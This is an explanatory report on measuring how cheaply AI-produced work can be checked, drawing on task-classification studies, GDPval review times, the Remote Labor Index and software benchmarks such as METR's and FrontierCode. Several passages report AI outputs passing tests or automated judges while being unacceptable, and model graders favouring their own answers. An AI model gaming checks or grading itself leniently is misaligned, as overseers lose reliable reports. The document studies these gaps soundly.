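Verification accounts for only one eighth of a task's score in the RL Feasibility Index. Two economists have used narrower criteria to sort tasks. Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, separated tasks by whether success has an observable measure, and Li Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, by whether the worker is producing something or judging it.

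### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

Acemoglu calls a task easy to learn if people can observe whether the work succeeded and a simple rule links what the worker does to that result. Boiling an egg is easy to learn because anyone can see whether the egg is hard-boiled, and that depends almost entirely on how long it boils. In a hard-to-learn task, the right action depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard to learn because there are many possible causes, and the patient may recover regardless of what the doctor prescribes. Acemoglu drew the distinction because the early evidence on AI at work came from easy tasks, and he thought forecasts of productivity growth based on that evidence would be too high.

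The first condition is close to Wei's requirement that everyone agree on what a good solution is. The second is about doing the work, and a task can be cheap to check without meeting it. Proving theorems, for example, would count as hard to learn, but a program can check a finished proof cheaply.

Some easy tasks are also expensive to check. A weld's strength may follow a simple rule about heat and time, and pulling the weld apart measures that strength exactly, but the test costs more than the weld and destroys it. Since other tasks are hard but cheap to check, the share of tasks that are easy is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share that can be checked cheaply.

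### From the distinction to a share of work

Acemoglu considers the tasks that AI affects, so the easy share is a share of exposed work, not of all paid work. If exposed tasks accounted for a fifth of all wages and 70% of that pay went to easy ones, easy tasks would account for 14% of all wages (0.2 × 70%), and the work behind the other four fifths would not be labelled easy or hard. Much of this unlabelled work is physical, and some of it, such as washing dishes, would easily meet both conditions.

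Labelling tasks as easy or hard to check is also error-prone, because a task statement describes what the worker does and usually leaves out the standard the result has to meet. Much of an interview with a credit card applicant consists of collecting names, addresses and other details that a clerk can compare with documents, although interviewing sounds like a matter of human judgement. Evaluating whether a project is feasible sounds like a calculation with a right answer, but the evaluation is hard to check. If a company rejects the project, nobody finds out whether it would have worked, and if the company goes ahead, the answer may take years.

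How much such mistakes matter for the final share depends on whether they cancel out. Let p be the true easy share, a the fraction of easy tasks that a sorting method labels easy, and b the fraction of hard tasks that it wrongly labels easy. Then

measured share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose the method labels 80% of easy tasks and 80% of hard tasks correctly, so that a is 0.8 and b is 0.2. A measured share of 70% then implies a true share of about 83%. If the method instead labels 95% of easy tasks correctly but labels 40% of hard ones as easy, the true share is about 55%. These numbers are invented, but the error rates are not far-fetched for a method that uses one sentence per task. Anyone who sorts tasks this way should hand-label a fresh random sample to measure a and b directly.

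### Execution and evaluation

Gan wanted to know which part of a job is left for people once a machine can produce a first version of the output. He had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score all 19,265 task statements in the November 2021 version of O\*NET from 0 to 100. A score of 100 means pure execution, such as drafting, calculating, building or entering data, while 0 means pure evaluation, such as reviewing, inspecting, diagnosing or approving, and 50 means an even mix. Gan left out the name of the occupation, which keeps stereotypes about a job out of the score but also removes the context that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink deliberately included.

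The rubric includes a warning to the model not to confuse execution with routine work. The first three columns of the table below come from Gan's worked examples. The last column gives an illustrative way someone might check the result.

| Task | Execution score | Routine? | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter patient data into a record system | 95 | Yes | Compare the record with the patient's form |
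| Compose background music for an advertisement | 88 | No | Ask listeners, who may disagree |
| Screen loan applications against set criteria | 10 | Yes | Run the criteria again in a program |
| Decide which grant proposals to fund on merit | 5 | No | Ask other scientists, or wait years for the research |

Both ends of the scale contain a task that takes little work to check and one that takes much more, so the execution score alone is a poor guide to checkability. The two are indirectly connected through evaluation tasks. To check whether an inspector was right to pass a weld, a second inspector usually has to look at the weld again, which takes about as long as the first inspection. Many evaluation tasks therefore have a checking-cost ratio near one unless a machine can repeat the judgement.

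On average, execution makes up 68% of task content across all 798 occupations in the data and 62% across the 400 white-collar ones. Evaluation makes up the rest. Gan gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones but didn't weight tasks by hours spent, so these are not shares of working time. Insurance underwriters are among the heaviest evaluators, with an execution share of 30%. The share is 43% for accountants and auditors, 73% for mathematicians and 81% for oral surgeons.

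Proofreaders have an execution share of 0.48, so slightly more than half of their work is evaluation. Yet they have the second-highest score of any occupation in the revised RL Feasibility Index. The evaluation share is therefore not the share of work that AI can't learn.

### The human audit

To test the scores, Gan drew 200 task statements at random and gave them to four people, who scored them separately without seeing the occupation titles or the model's answers. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of the four people's scores.

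The four human coders disagreed a lot, with any two differing by an average of 24 points on the same task and their scores correlating at only 0.52. Gan also left out each coder in turn and compared how well that coder and the model predicted the average of the other three. The model did better in all four cases, with a typical correlation of 0.78 against the coder's 0.63. The average of all four coders is still somewhat noisy, and Gan calculates that even perfect scores would have correlated with it at only about 0.89.

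So the model is a good stand-in for a panel of people, though Gan is clear that no outside standard can show whether the panel is right. For estimating a share, the coders' differences in level are a bigger problem than their differences in ranking. The lowest-scoring coder gave the 200 tasks an average execution score of 55.5, and the highest-scoring gave them 74.3. Evaluation is therefore 45% of the sample by the first coder's scores and 26% by the second's, even though both used the same definition and read the same sentences.

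### Employment in execution-heavy occupations

If AI is taking over execution and leaving evaluation to people, employment should have weakened in execution-heavy occupations after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Gan tested this with official employment figures for 323 groups of white-collar occupations from 2012 to 2025.

Execution-heavy occupations grew more slowly, but they had been doing so for a decade. The table compares two occupations whose execution shares differ by 0.1, or roughly one standard deviation among white-collar occupations.

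| Period | Slower growth per year for an execution share 0.1 higher |
|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 2016–2019 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 2019–2022 | 1.0 percentage points |
| 2022–2025 | 1.4 percentage points |

Gan found no statistically detectable break after 2022, but the test could reliably detect only a change of about 0.9 points on the table's scale, enough to nearly double the relationship or nearly eliminate it. The test could therefore have missed a modest effect of AI. Still, the figures show that most of the pattern started too early for generative AI to have caused it.

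The pattern is also weaker among similar jobs. From 2019 to 2025, after controlling for how routine the work was and how well AI could do it, occupations with an execution share 0.1 higher had about 7% lower employment growth. When Gan compared occupations only within the same broad family, such as management or office support, the gap shrank to 1.4% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The larger figure mostly reflects differences in growth between families, which ageing populations, regulation or offshoring could cause without AI. Average pay also rose faster in execution-heavy occupations, which doesn't fit a simple fall in demand. Employers may have valued the remaining workers more, or the lowest-paid workers may just have left first.

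Gan did find that recent job losses were concentrated in white-collar occupations with both high execution shares and high recorded use of Claude. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 4.6% between 2022 and 2025, while it grew by 6.9% in occupations that were low on both. This suggests a link, but the Claude records begin only in December 2024, so they can't establish whether the use of Claude or the job losses came first. Gan also couldn't confirm that the two factors together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Comparing the same occupation across industries gave only weak and inconsistent signs that early use of AI made a difference. Gan found no extra job losses among people aged 22 to 30, but the test couldn't count people who were never hired.

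Ratings from O\*NET's own surveys predicted employment growth better than the new score did. These ratings measure how much each occupation involves evaluation activities, such as inspecting, monitoring and judging information against standards. In Gan's fullest comparison, a composite of the ratings explained an additional 5.8% of the variation in employment growth, while the execution share explained an additional 1.1%. Gan's score has the advantage of covering single tasks rather than whole occupations, so researchers can compare it with other task-level scores, including any future score for checkability.

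### Scores that mention verifiability

At least one other group has included verifiable success in a rubric for all of O\*NET. *Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures* used GPT-4.1-mini to score 18,796 tasks from 0 to 5 on five dimensions. On the judgement dimension, a task scores 0 if it needs heavy subjective judgement, ethical decisions or a legally accountable signature, and 5 if it needs little judgement and has "clear, verifiable success criteria".

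A task can fit both ends of that scale. Signing off a set of accounts requires a legally accountable person, but another accountant may be able to verify the figures easily. If a model has to give the task one number, that number depends on which half of the definition it applies.

This may help explain why the score was unstable. The researchers reworded the instructions and had a random sample of 100 tasks scored again. The two sets of judgement scores had a correlation of only 0.58, compared with 0.78 to 0.91 for the other four dimensions. The new wording also changed the meaning slightly, because a 5 now required the task to follow "clear-cut rules". A proof has a verifiable outcome but no such rules for finding it, so it could reasonably score high under the first version and low under the second.

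The correlation makes the instability look somewhat worse than it is, though. The average task's judgement score moved by 0.70 points, not much more than the 0.61 points for its score on how digital the task is, yet the digital scores had a correlation of 0.88. Judgement scores probably vary less between tasks, so shifts of similar size change the tasks' ranking more. The researchers left judgement out of their main index and treated it as a separate measure.

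The judgement scores are still informative about physical work. Helpers to painters and plasterers scored the maximum 5.00, above typists at 4.62 and bookkeeping clerks at 3.93. Underwriters scored 2.42 and physical therapists 1.49. More digital occupations tended to score lower for clear criteria and freedom from judgement (correlation −0.50). If much manual work has clear success criteria, an estimate based on the RL Feasibility Index, which gives physical tasks zero, will leave out a large amount of work that people can check but current AI models can't do.

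Job advertisements are another source of task descriptions. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) covers 750 million Chinese advertisements and scores tasks on how far rules can capture them, how serious errors are, and how much they depend on human judgement and trust. None of these scores measures checkability. The error score could still help an estimator set the threshold, because work where mistakes are serious needs a more reliable check, which raises the checking-cost ratio.

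### A definition based on cost

Acemoglu's distinction depends on whether success has a measure, and Gan's scores show how much of the work is itself judging. Neither includes the price of a check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, define a share that does. They call it human measurability, and in words their formula is

human measurability = the share of tasks for which the cost of verification is less than B

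where B is the most that someone would pay to verify the task. They also require that a human expert can establish whether the output is right within an acceptable time.

The four tasks in the first section's table illustrate the formula. If a checker costs $60 an hour, checking the logo costs $6, the ledger $15, the bug fix $60 and the merger advice $12,000. On cost alone, the logo and the ledger pass when B is $50, so the share is 50%. When B is $100, the bug fix passes too, and the share is 75%. The requirement about experts would exclude the logo at either budget, because two designers agree only 55% of the time and there is no right answer for them to establish.

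A single budget for every task is also unrealistic. A client with a billion dollars at stake would pay $12,000 for a second opinion, while nobody would pay $60 to check a routine letter. Setting B at a tenth of what each task costs to produce would turn the formula into a limit of 0.1 on the ratio of checking cost to production cost. The ledger and the logo would then pass on cost, and the other two tasks would fail. Either version requires an estimate of how long each task takes to check, which has to come from records of people checking real work.

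## How long real work takes to check and how often experts agree

OpenAI collected records of this kind when it built GDPval, a benchmark that compares AI models with experienced professionals. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with files to work from, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The average task takes an expert about seven hours to complete.

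For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's version with a human expert's and chose the better one or called a tie. The graders weren't told which was which, but they could sometimes tell from the style. For example, Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

### What an expert's verdict costs

Patwardhan and colleagues report both numbers needed for the checking-cost ratio, the cost of judging an output divided by the cost of producing it.

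| | Time | Cost at median wages |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | 404 minutes | $361 |
| Reviewing a model's version | 109 minutes | $86 |
| Ratio | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The review times come from monitoring software, but the production times come from the experts who wrote the tasks, with corrections by other experts. If those experts overstated their hours by half, the true ratio would be about 0.40. The review times also cover only each grader's first look at a task, which includes reading the request and the files, so a second attempt at the same task would probably take less time to review. The graders also had a finished human version for comparison, which an employer usually wouldn't have.

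To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the human's and 0.5 for a tie, then subtracted the difference between two graders' scores from 1. If one grader picked a winner and the other called a tie, that counted as half agreement. Average agreement between two experts was 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected from two people choosing by coin toss.

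The 70.8% agreement rate can be used to estimate how reliable a single expert is. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and each expert independently finds the right answer with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so q is about 0.82. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time, but three reviews raise the ratio from 0.27 to 0.81. If the experts disagree because their tastes differ, there is no right answer, and paying for more of them won't help.

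The average GDPval task therefore fails the stricter threshold from the first section, which requires a ratio of at most 0.1 and agreement of at least 90%. It narrowly meets the looser threshold of 0.3 and 70%.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, using rubrics that experts had written and reviewed. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, five points below the human figure, after the researchers excluded 12 tasks that it often couldn't grade. Under the same assumptions, the grader would be right about 74% of the time and make nearly one and a half times as many mistakes as an expert. It also agreed with experts less often on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers.

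A model's version can lose the comparison and still be good enough to use. When other experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the expert preferred the model's version. A buyer who only needed usable work might therefore have accepted roughly 70% of the losing versions. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", which covers work such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, so a buyer could review dozens of outputs without seeing such a case.

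### Trying the model first

Patwardhan and colleagues use the review times to calculate whether a professional would save time by giving a task to a model first. The professional reviews the model's work and either accepts it or does the whole task again by hand. On average this takes

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, H is the time the professional would need alone, and w is the chance that the model's version is good enough. They estimate w from how often graders preferred the model's version to the human one.

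GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and had a w of 39%. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, compared with 404 for the professional alone. GPT-5 produced a first version 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it this way made the professional only 1.12 times as fast. The last two rows of the table combine GPT-5's working time with invented acceptance rates.

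| Model | Chance of acceptance | Expected time | Speed compared with expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 0.87 times |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| Hypothetical | 80% | 194 minutes | 2.1 times |
| Hypothetical | 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

Trying the model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) / H. Since models work quickly, this threshold is barely higher than R / H, the ratio of checking time to the time the expert needs to do the task. With a ratio of 0.27, the model has to succeed on about 28% of tasks for the expert to break even, and GPT-4o's success rate was well below that. Even with a perfect model, an expert who still reviews everything can't finish the work more than 1/0.27, or 3.7, times as fast, however quickly the model produces it.

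The professional could also keep asking the model for new versions until one is acceptable. The expected time is then (M + R) / w, which for GPT-5 is about 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast as working alone. Patwardhan and colleagues think this estimate is too pessimistic, because a professional would improve the request after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. But applying the average success rate to every task makes it too optimistic in another way. If GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, its average would still be 39%, but the professional would never get an acceptable version of half the work.

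The calculation also assumes that a single review is always correct, which seems unlikely given 71% agreement. It leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. On the other hand, it includes the cost of reviewing the model's work but not the human's, even though many employers would review both.

The acceptance rates are out of date. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the 2025 study, with 47.6% of its work at least as good as the expert's. In early June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the GDPval ranking run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with a score of 1890, and GPT-5.5 came second. Developers have released stronger models since. The ranking score isn't a percentage of work that experts would accept, so it can't replace w in the formula. The review time may stay accurate for longer, because it depends mostly on how fast people read and think.

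### Judging freelance projects as a client would

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests models on larger pieces of work, and its checking-cost ratio is much lower. It contains 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, product designs, animations and data analysis. The professionals who did the original work reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5 hours.

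The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but an output could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design. They then asked evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the output as the commissioned work. Three evaluators compared the AI's files with the client's brief and the professional's version, and the majority verdict decided the result. Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, and evaluators were asked to take no more than 20.

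One evaluation therefore took about 0.7% as long as the work, and all three together took about 2%. GDPval's ratio for a single review is roughly 40 times as high, partly because of the time limit and partly because most of the AI work was very bad. In a sample of about 400 evaluations, nearly 18% of outputs had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. An evaluator can reject an eight-second video almost at once if the client asked for eight minutes, but has to watch all of a good video before accepting it. Evaluation time will probably rise relative to work time as the models improve, even if the projects stay the same.

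The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time but, as with the exposure ratings, high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every answer is "no". The best model in the original study completed 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of outputs at random would agree about 94% of the time, so the 94.4% figure is weak evidence that people agree on which work is good. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work gets more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and allowing more time.

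In a separate exercise, evaluators compared two AI models' work on the same project and said which was better, or that they were equal. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices, and chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. People seem to agree fairly well on which work is better, but less well on whether the difference is large enough to matter.

Success rates have risen a lot since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5 when it covered the update in July.

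One project in the update shows how a quick look can miss bad work. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive image made with a picture generator, but the 3D model the image was supposed to show was crude and malformed. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge that opens and inspects the files. The team adjusted the judge until it accepted about 3% of earlier models' work, as people had. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.3%. A firm that relied on the judge to accept work would mostly be accepting bad work. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could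 still help a developer see which of two models is better.

Both benchmarks also favour work that is easy to judge. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and projects that involve working with a client or team. GDPval leaves out work that depends on private data, conversations or a lot of unwritten knowledge, and graders considered 89% of its requests well specified. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't imply that AI could do whole jobs. For the same reason, the average digital task is probably harder to check than the tasks in these benchmarks.

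### Software that passes its tests

METR's work with maintainers, described in the first section, showed that many software changes that pass the tests aren't good enough to merge, even though software should be the easiest kind of work to check. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) looked at what was wrong with such changes and how long they would take to fix.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real problems from two large open-source projects. In 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points, it passed the tests that human developers had written. METR then read 15 of its changes closely, including four that had passed, and found none that was ready to merge. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly.

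METR estimated that the passing changes would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the 78 minutes that the original developers had spent on the work. The average for all 15 changes was 42 minutes. These are rough estimates for a model that is now old, made by people who didn't maintain the projects, but they suggest that GDPval's formula is too harsh in assuming that a professional must start again whenever a model fails. If repairing failed GDPval work also took 42/78 of the time needed to do it from scratch, the expected time with GPT-5 would fall from 360 minutes to about 246, and the speed-up would rise from 1.12 to 1.6.

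The later study with maintainers shows how much the choice of check can affect a measure of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR calculated a horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' judgments. The exact figures are unstable because most of the tasks are of similar length, but the gap is too large to dismiss. There is much weaker evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates are also rising more slowly than test scores.

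The maintainers' disagreements were often about final details. Of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged, they accepted only about two-thirds but rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being ready. METR didn't report the review times it collected, so the study can't be used to compare the time spent checking work with the time spent doing it.

Developers can build automatic checks that come closer to a maintainer's standard, but doing so takes a lot of time. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition for which maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. The grading combines ordinary tests, limits on which files a change may touch, and written criteria for a model judge. It also runs the AI's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test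 that passes there isn't detecting the problem.

Maintainers tried to pass their own checks with lazy or wrong solutions, and wrote valid alternatives to see whether the checks were too strict. They also had to decide which faults should block a change. In one task, the AI had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The program's output was identical, but the change failed because any later edit to the function would have affected only the first line.

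Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria, especially for thoroughness. For example, a model asked to fix a bug in one place should also fix the same bug in similar code. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Changes get partial credit for quality but score zero if they fail any blocking criterion, so 45.5% is not the share of changes a maintainer would merge.

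If eight models each make five attempts at a task, 40 hours of preparation comes to one hour per attempt. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition used a reference solution that differed from the one the project had originally merged, often because reviewers had found subtle problems. Checking the tests also took skilled work when OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Five experienced engineers independently reviewed each task that an automated search had flagged as possibly faulty.

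Similar checks in other fields, such as the tax and legal checklists in the first section, can also miss problems. If roughly half of the software changes that pass their tests are unacceptable, even after decades of work on testing, an estimator shouldn't assume that a tax return or memo is acceptable because it passes a simpler check.

The gap could be smaller in some of these fields, though. Large open-source projects have unusually high standards because hundreds of people will later read and change the code. A memo that one person reads once, or a program written for a single analysis, doesn't need to be easy to maintain. So the gap may depend more on how long people will use the work than on the industry.

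### Correcting a score with real checks

These measurements suggest a way to correct scores based on task descriptions. An estimator can use the scores to label every task as checkable or not, then use the labels to choose a sample. The final estimate of the share of work that is checkable should depend on what happens when people check real outputs from that sample.

1. Fix the standard and the threshold before looking at any results. "A client would accept it" and "it passes the tests" will give different shares.
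2. Draw a random sample of tasks from each label and collect realistic outputs for them, about half of which should be acceptable. If nearly all are bad, checkers will agree just by rejecting everything, as they did in the Remote Labor Index.
3. Have at least two qualified people check each output separately and record their times. Keep the times for accepted and rejected outputs apart, then average them in the proportions expected in real use.
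4. Calculate each task's ratio from the observed times, and measure agreement across groups of similar tasks. Two people can easily agree on a single output by luck.

The ratio should include every reviewer and any preparation:

corrected ratio = (k × R + P / N) / H

Here k is the number of reviewers needed for the required reliability, R is the time one review takes, P is the time spent preparing the check, N is the number of outputs that share that preparation, and H is the time a person needs to do the work. A task passes if its ratio is low enough, its group has enough agreement, and it meets any limits on delay and gaming.

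The corrected share is then

corrected share = L × h + (1 − L) × m

where L is the share of tasks labelled checkable, h is the fraction of those that pass when people check real work, and m is the fraction of the other tasks that pass. Suppose the scores label 40% of tasks as checkable, but only half of those pass, along with 10% of the rest. The corrected share is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. These numbers are invented. An estimator who can't collect a sample could use GDPval's ratio of about 0.25 and agreement of about 70% as a starting point for professional documents, but should give a wide range.

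None of the studies above timed employees as they reviewed AI work in their normal jobs, where they know more about the context but may also be in a hurry. A sample from real workplaces would therefore be especially valuable, and it needn't be large. With 100 tasks from each label and the pass rates in the example, the corrected share would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Reviewing each of the 200 tasks twice, at GDPval's average of $86 per review, would cost $34,400, plus the cost of collecting the outputs. Measuring agreement reliably within small groups of tasks would require more reviews.

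## From task scores to a share of all paid work

The corrected share in the last section counts each task in the database once, whether it fills most of a worker's day or is done once a year. If 26% of tasks pass, those tasks could make up much more or less than 26% of paid work. To get a share of paid work, an estimator has to weight each task, and the choice of weights can matter more than any dispute about which tasks are checkable.

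### Five shares for one occupation

The accounts officer is an invented occupation with five tasks. Two of them meet a threshold that requires a checking-cost ratio of at most 0.1 and agreement of at least 90%. Junior staff do those two for $25 an hour, and senior staff do the other three for $50. The frequencies and hours are averages over everyone in the occupation.

| Task | Checkable | Importance (1–5) | Times a year | Hours each time | Hours a year | Hourly pay |
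|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match payments to invoices | Yes | 4 | 780 | 0.5 | 390 | $25 |
| Prepare the payroll | Yes | 5 | 24 | 10 | 240 | $25 |
| Advise managers on spending | No | 4 | 260 | 2 | 520 | $50 |
| Negotiate with suppliers | No | 4 | 104 | 5 | 520 | $50 |
| Plan the next quarter's budget | No | 3 | 4 | 80 | 320 | $50 |

The checkable share of this occupation could be anything from 19% to 69%.

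| Weight | Calculation | Checkable share |
|---|---|---|
| Every task counts once | 2 / 5 | 40% |
| Importance | 9 / 20 | 45% |
| How often people do the task | 804 / 1,172 | 69% |
| Hours | 630 / 1,990 | 32% |
| Pay | $15,750 / $83,750 | 19% |

The work and the checks are the same in every row. Weighting by hours gives the share of the officers' time that goes on checkable tasks, and weighting by pay gives the share of labour costs. The other three weights are substitutes for when those numbers aren't available.

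Importance ratings are a poor substitute for hours spent. On O\*NET's scale, the most important task can count for at most five times as much as the least important one, while the hours people spend on two tasks can differ by a factor of hundreds. This helps explain why importance weights made almost no difference to the occupation scores in the RL Feasibility Index. Using importance weights also shrinks the task list slightly, because some tasks have no valid rating. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which matches O\*NET tasks with the skills that programmers write for AI agents, dropped 846 of 18,797 tasks for this reason. That left 17,951, the same number as in the index.

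### Estimating time from how often people do a task

O\*NET doesn't record how long tasks take. The closest thing it has is a survey question about how often workers do each task. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses the answers to estimate how workers divide their time.

The survey first asks workers whether a task is part of their job. Those who say yes then choose one of seven frequencies, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". Bouquet and Sheffi turn these into 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080 times a year. A daily task gets 260 because there are about 260 working days in a year, and an hourly task gets 2,080 because that is the number of hours in a full-time year. Workers who never do the task count as zero. The estimate is then

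task share = average times a year for this task / average times a year for all the occupation's tasks

Suppose 80% of accounts officers match payments, and half of those do it daily and half several times a day. Averaged over all accounts officers, that is 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 780), or 416 times a year.

Dividing by the total gives a share of time only if every task takes equally long. In the invented occupation it gives 69%, more than double the true share of hours, because matching payments happens often but is quick. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to rare tasks that take a long time. When they recalculated the shares assuming that non-routine tasks take twice as long as routine ones, the original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the new ones. When they assumed five times as long, this fell to 56%.

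That test is less reassuring for an estimate of the checkable share, because the errors may all point the same way. An hourly task can't take more than an hour, while a yearly task can take weeks. If the quick, frequent tasks are also the ones that are easy to check, frequency weights will make the checkable share too high. Let s be the share by frequency, and suppose that uncheckable tasks take λ times as long as checkable ones. The share of time is then

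time share = s / (s + λ × (1 − s))

If s is 50%, the time share is 33% when λ is 2 and 17% when λ is 5. Nobody has measured λ for the whole economy, but it is probably above 1.

Weighting tasks by frequency also excludes far more of them than weighting by importance. O\*NET has frequency ratings for only about 12,500 of its tasks, and Bouquet and Sheffi removed those with unstable estimates, which left 11,775 tasks in 661 occupations.

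*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) describes two other ways to weight tasks within a job. The standard exposure measure counts a supplemental task as half a core task. Researchers using Anthropic's data asked Claude to estimate how long each task takes. Those are at least estimates of duration, but they are still guesses. For a single occupation, two-week diaries from twenty workers would probably be better than any of these methods.

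Despite its weaknesses, the frequency method shows that work is concentrated in a small number of tasks. On average, an occupation's top three tasks account for 31% of its labour and the top five for 46%. In an occupation with 19 tasks, the median number, three tasks would account for 16% if all tasks took equal time. Across the economy, 425 tasks, or 5% of those in Bouquet and Sheffi's final data, account for 51% of pay.

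Anyone planning to time real checks, as the last section recommends, can draw tasks with probability proportional to the pay attached to them. The sample will then contain more of the tasks that account for the most pay, and the fraction that passes will estimate the pay-weighted share without further weighting.

### From hours to pay

To combine occupations, multiply each occupation's total pay by the share of its time that goes on checkable tasks, add up the results and divide by total pay:

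checkable share of pay = sum of (occupation's wage bill × checkable share of its time) / total wage bill

Published wage data usually give one average wage per occupation, so weighting by these wages captures differences in pay between occupations but not between tasks within an occupation. An hour of payroll and an hour of negotiation are treated as equally expensive. The accounts officers would therefore come out at 32%, the same as when weighting by hours, although the true figure is 19%.

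The differences between occupations are large enough to matter. Bouquet and Sheffi calculated the share of US work exposed to AI in 2024, using the categories from *GPTs are GPTs*.

| Exposure | Share of labour | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 33.6% |
| A chatbot alone could halve the time | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| A model built into other software could halve the time | 42.0% | 51.2% |

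The checkable share of work would also depend on the weights if checkable tasks were concentrated in well-paid or badly paid occupations, although exposure is not the same as checkability. Many occupations lack usable task data, so the figures cover the equivalent of 83.6 million full-time workers, compared with about 160 million people who had jobs in the US that year.

The exposed share of pay also depends on how much credit the software-dependent tasks get. It is 66% with full credit, 41% with half credit, as in the standard measure, and 15% with none. Mouchel and colleagues call the amount of credit "a choice that no data can settle". In their index, that choice determined whether more or fewer workers counted as exposed than in the 2023 benchmark.

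Anyone estimating the checkable share must also decide how to count tasks that would be cheap to check if somebody first wrote a test suite, scanned the paper records or compiled an answer key. An estimate of what firms can check today should exclude these tasks. An estimate for AI developers could count them almost fully, because developers can spread the cost of the preparation over thousands of attempts.

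### Work that O\*NET doesn't list

Weights can't correct for tasks that are missing from the list. To find out how many are missing, Wang, Haupt and colleagues built new task lists for six occupations from interviews with workers (*TaskNet*, 2026). *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the method. The researchers interviewed 132 people about their everyday work and used software to condense the resulting 2,726 reports into 202 task statements. Another 318 workers rated the statements for relevance and importance. Analysts at the O\*NET Center accepted all 202, but the statements may not be in the public database.

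Of the 202 statements, 79 (39%) had no counterpart in O\*NET, and 58 refined an existing description. TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks reported by workers whose interviews the researchers hadn't used to build the lists, and O\*NET covered 79%. So the statements missing from O\*NET probably account for less than 39% of what people do.

The interviews also missed some of O\*NET's tasks. TaskNet matched only 75% of the 118 tasks that O\*NET lists for the six occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). Workers may rarely do the other 30 or so, or may not have thought to mention them.

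Wang and colleagues didn't measure how hard the missing tasks are to check, but there is reason to think many are harder than average. A task is more likely to get onto an official list if it has a familiar name and leaves a product, such as a payroll or a contract. A product gives a checker something to inspect. Settling a quarrel between two teams or noticing that a regular customer has stopped calling leaves nothing to inspect. Some of the new tasks involve judging AI's output. EconoTimes mentions evaluating AI systems and reviewing AI-written legal material, and checking a review usually means repeating it.

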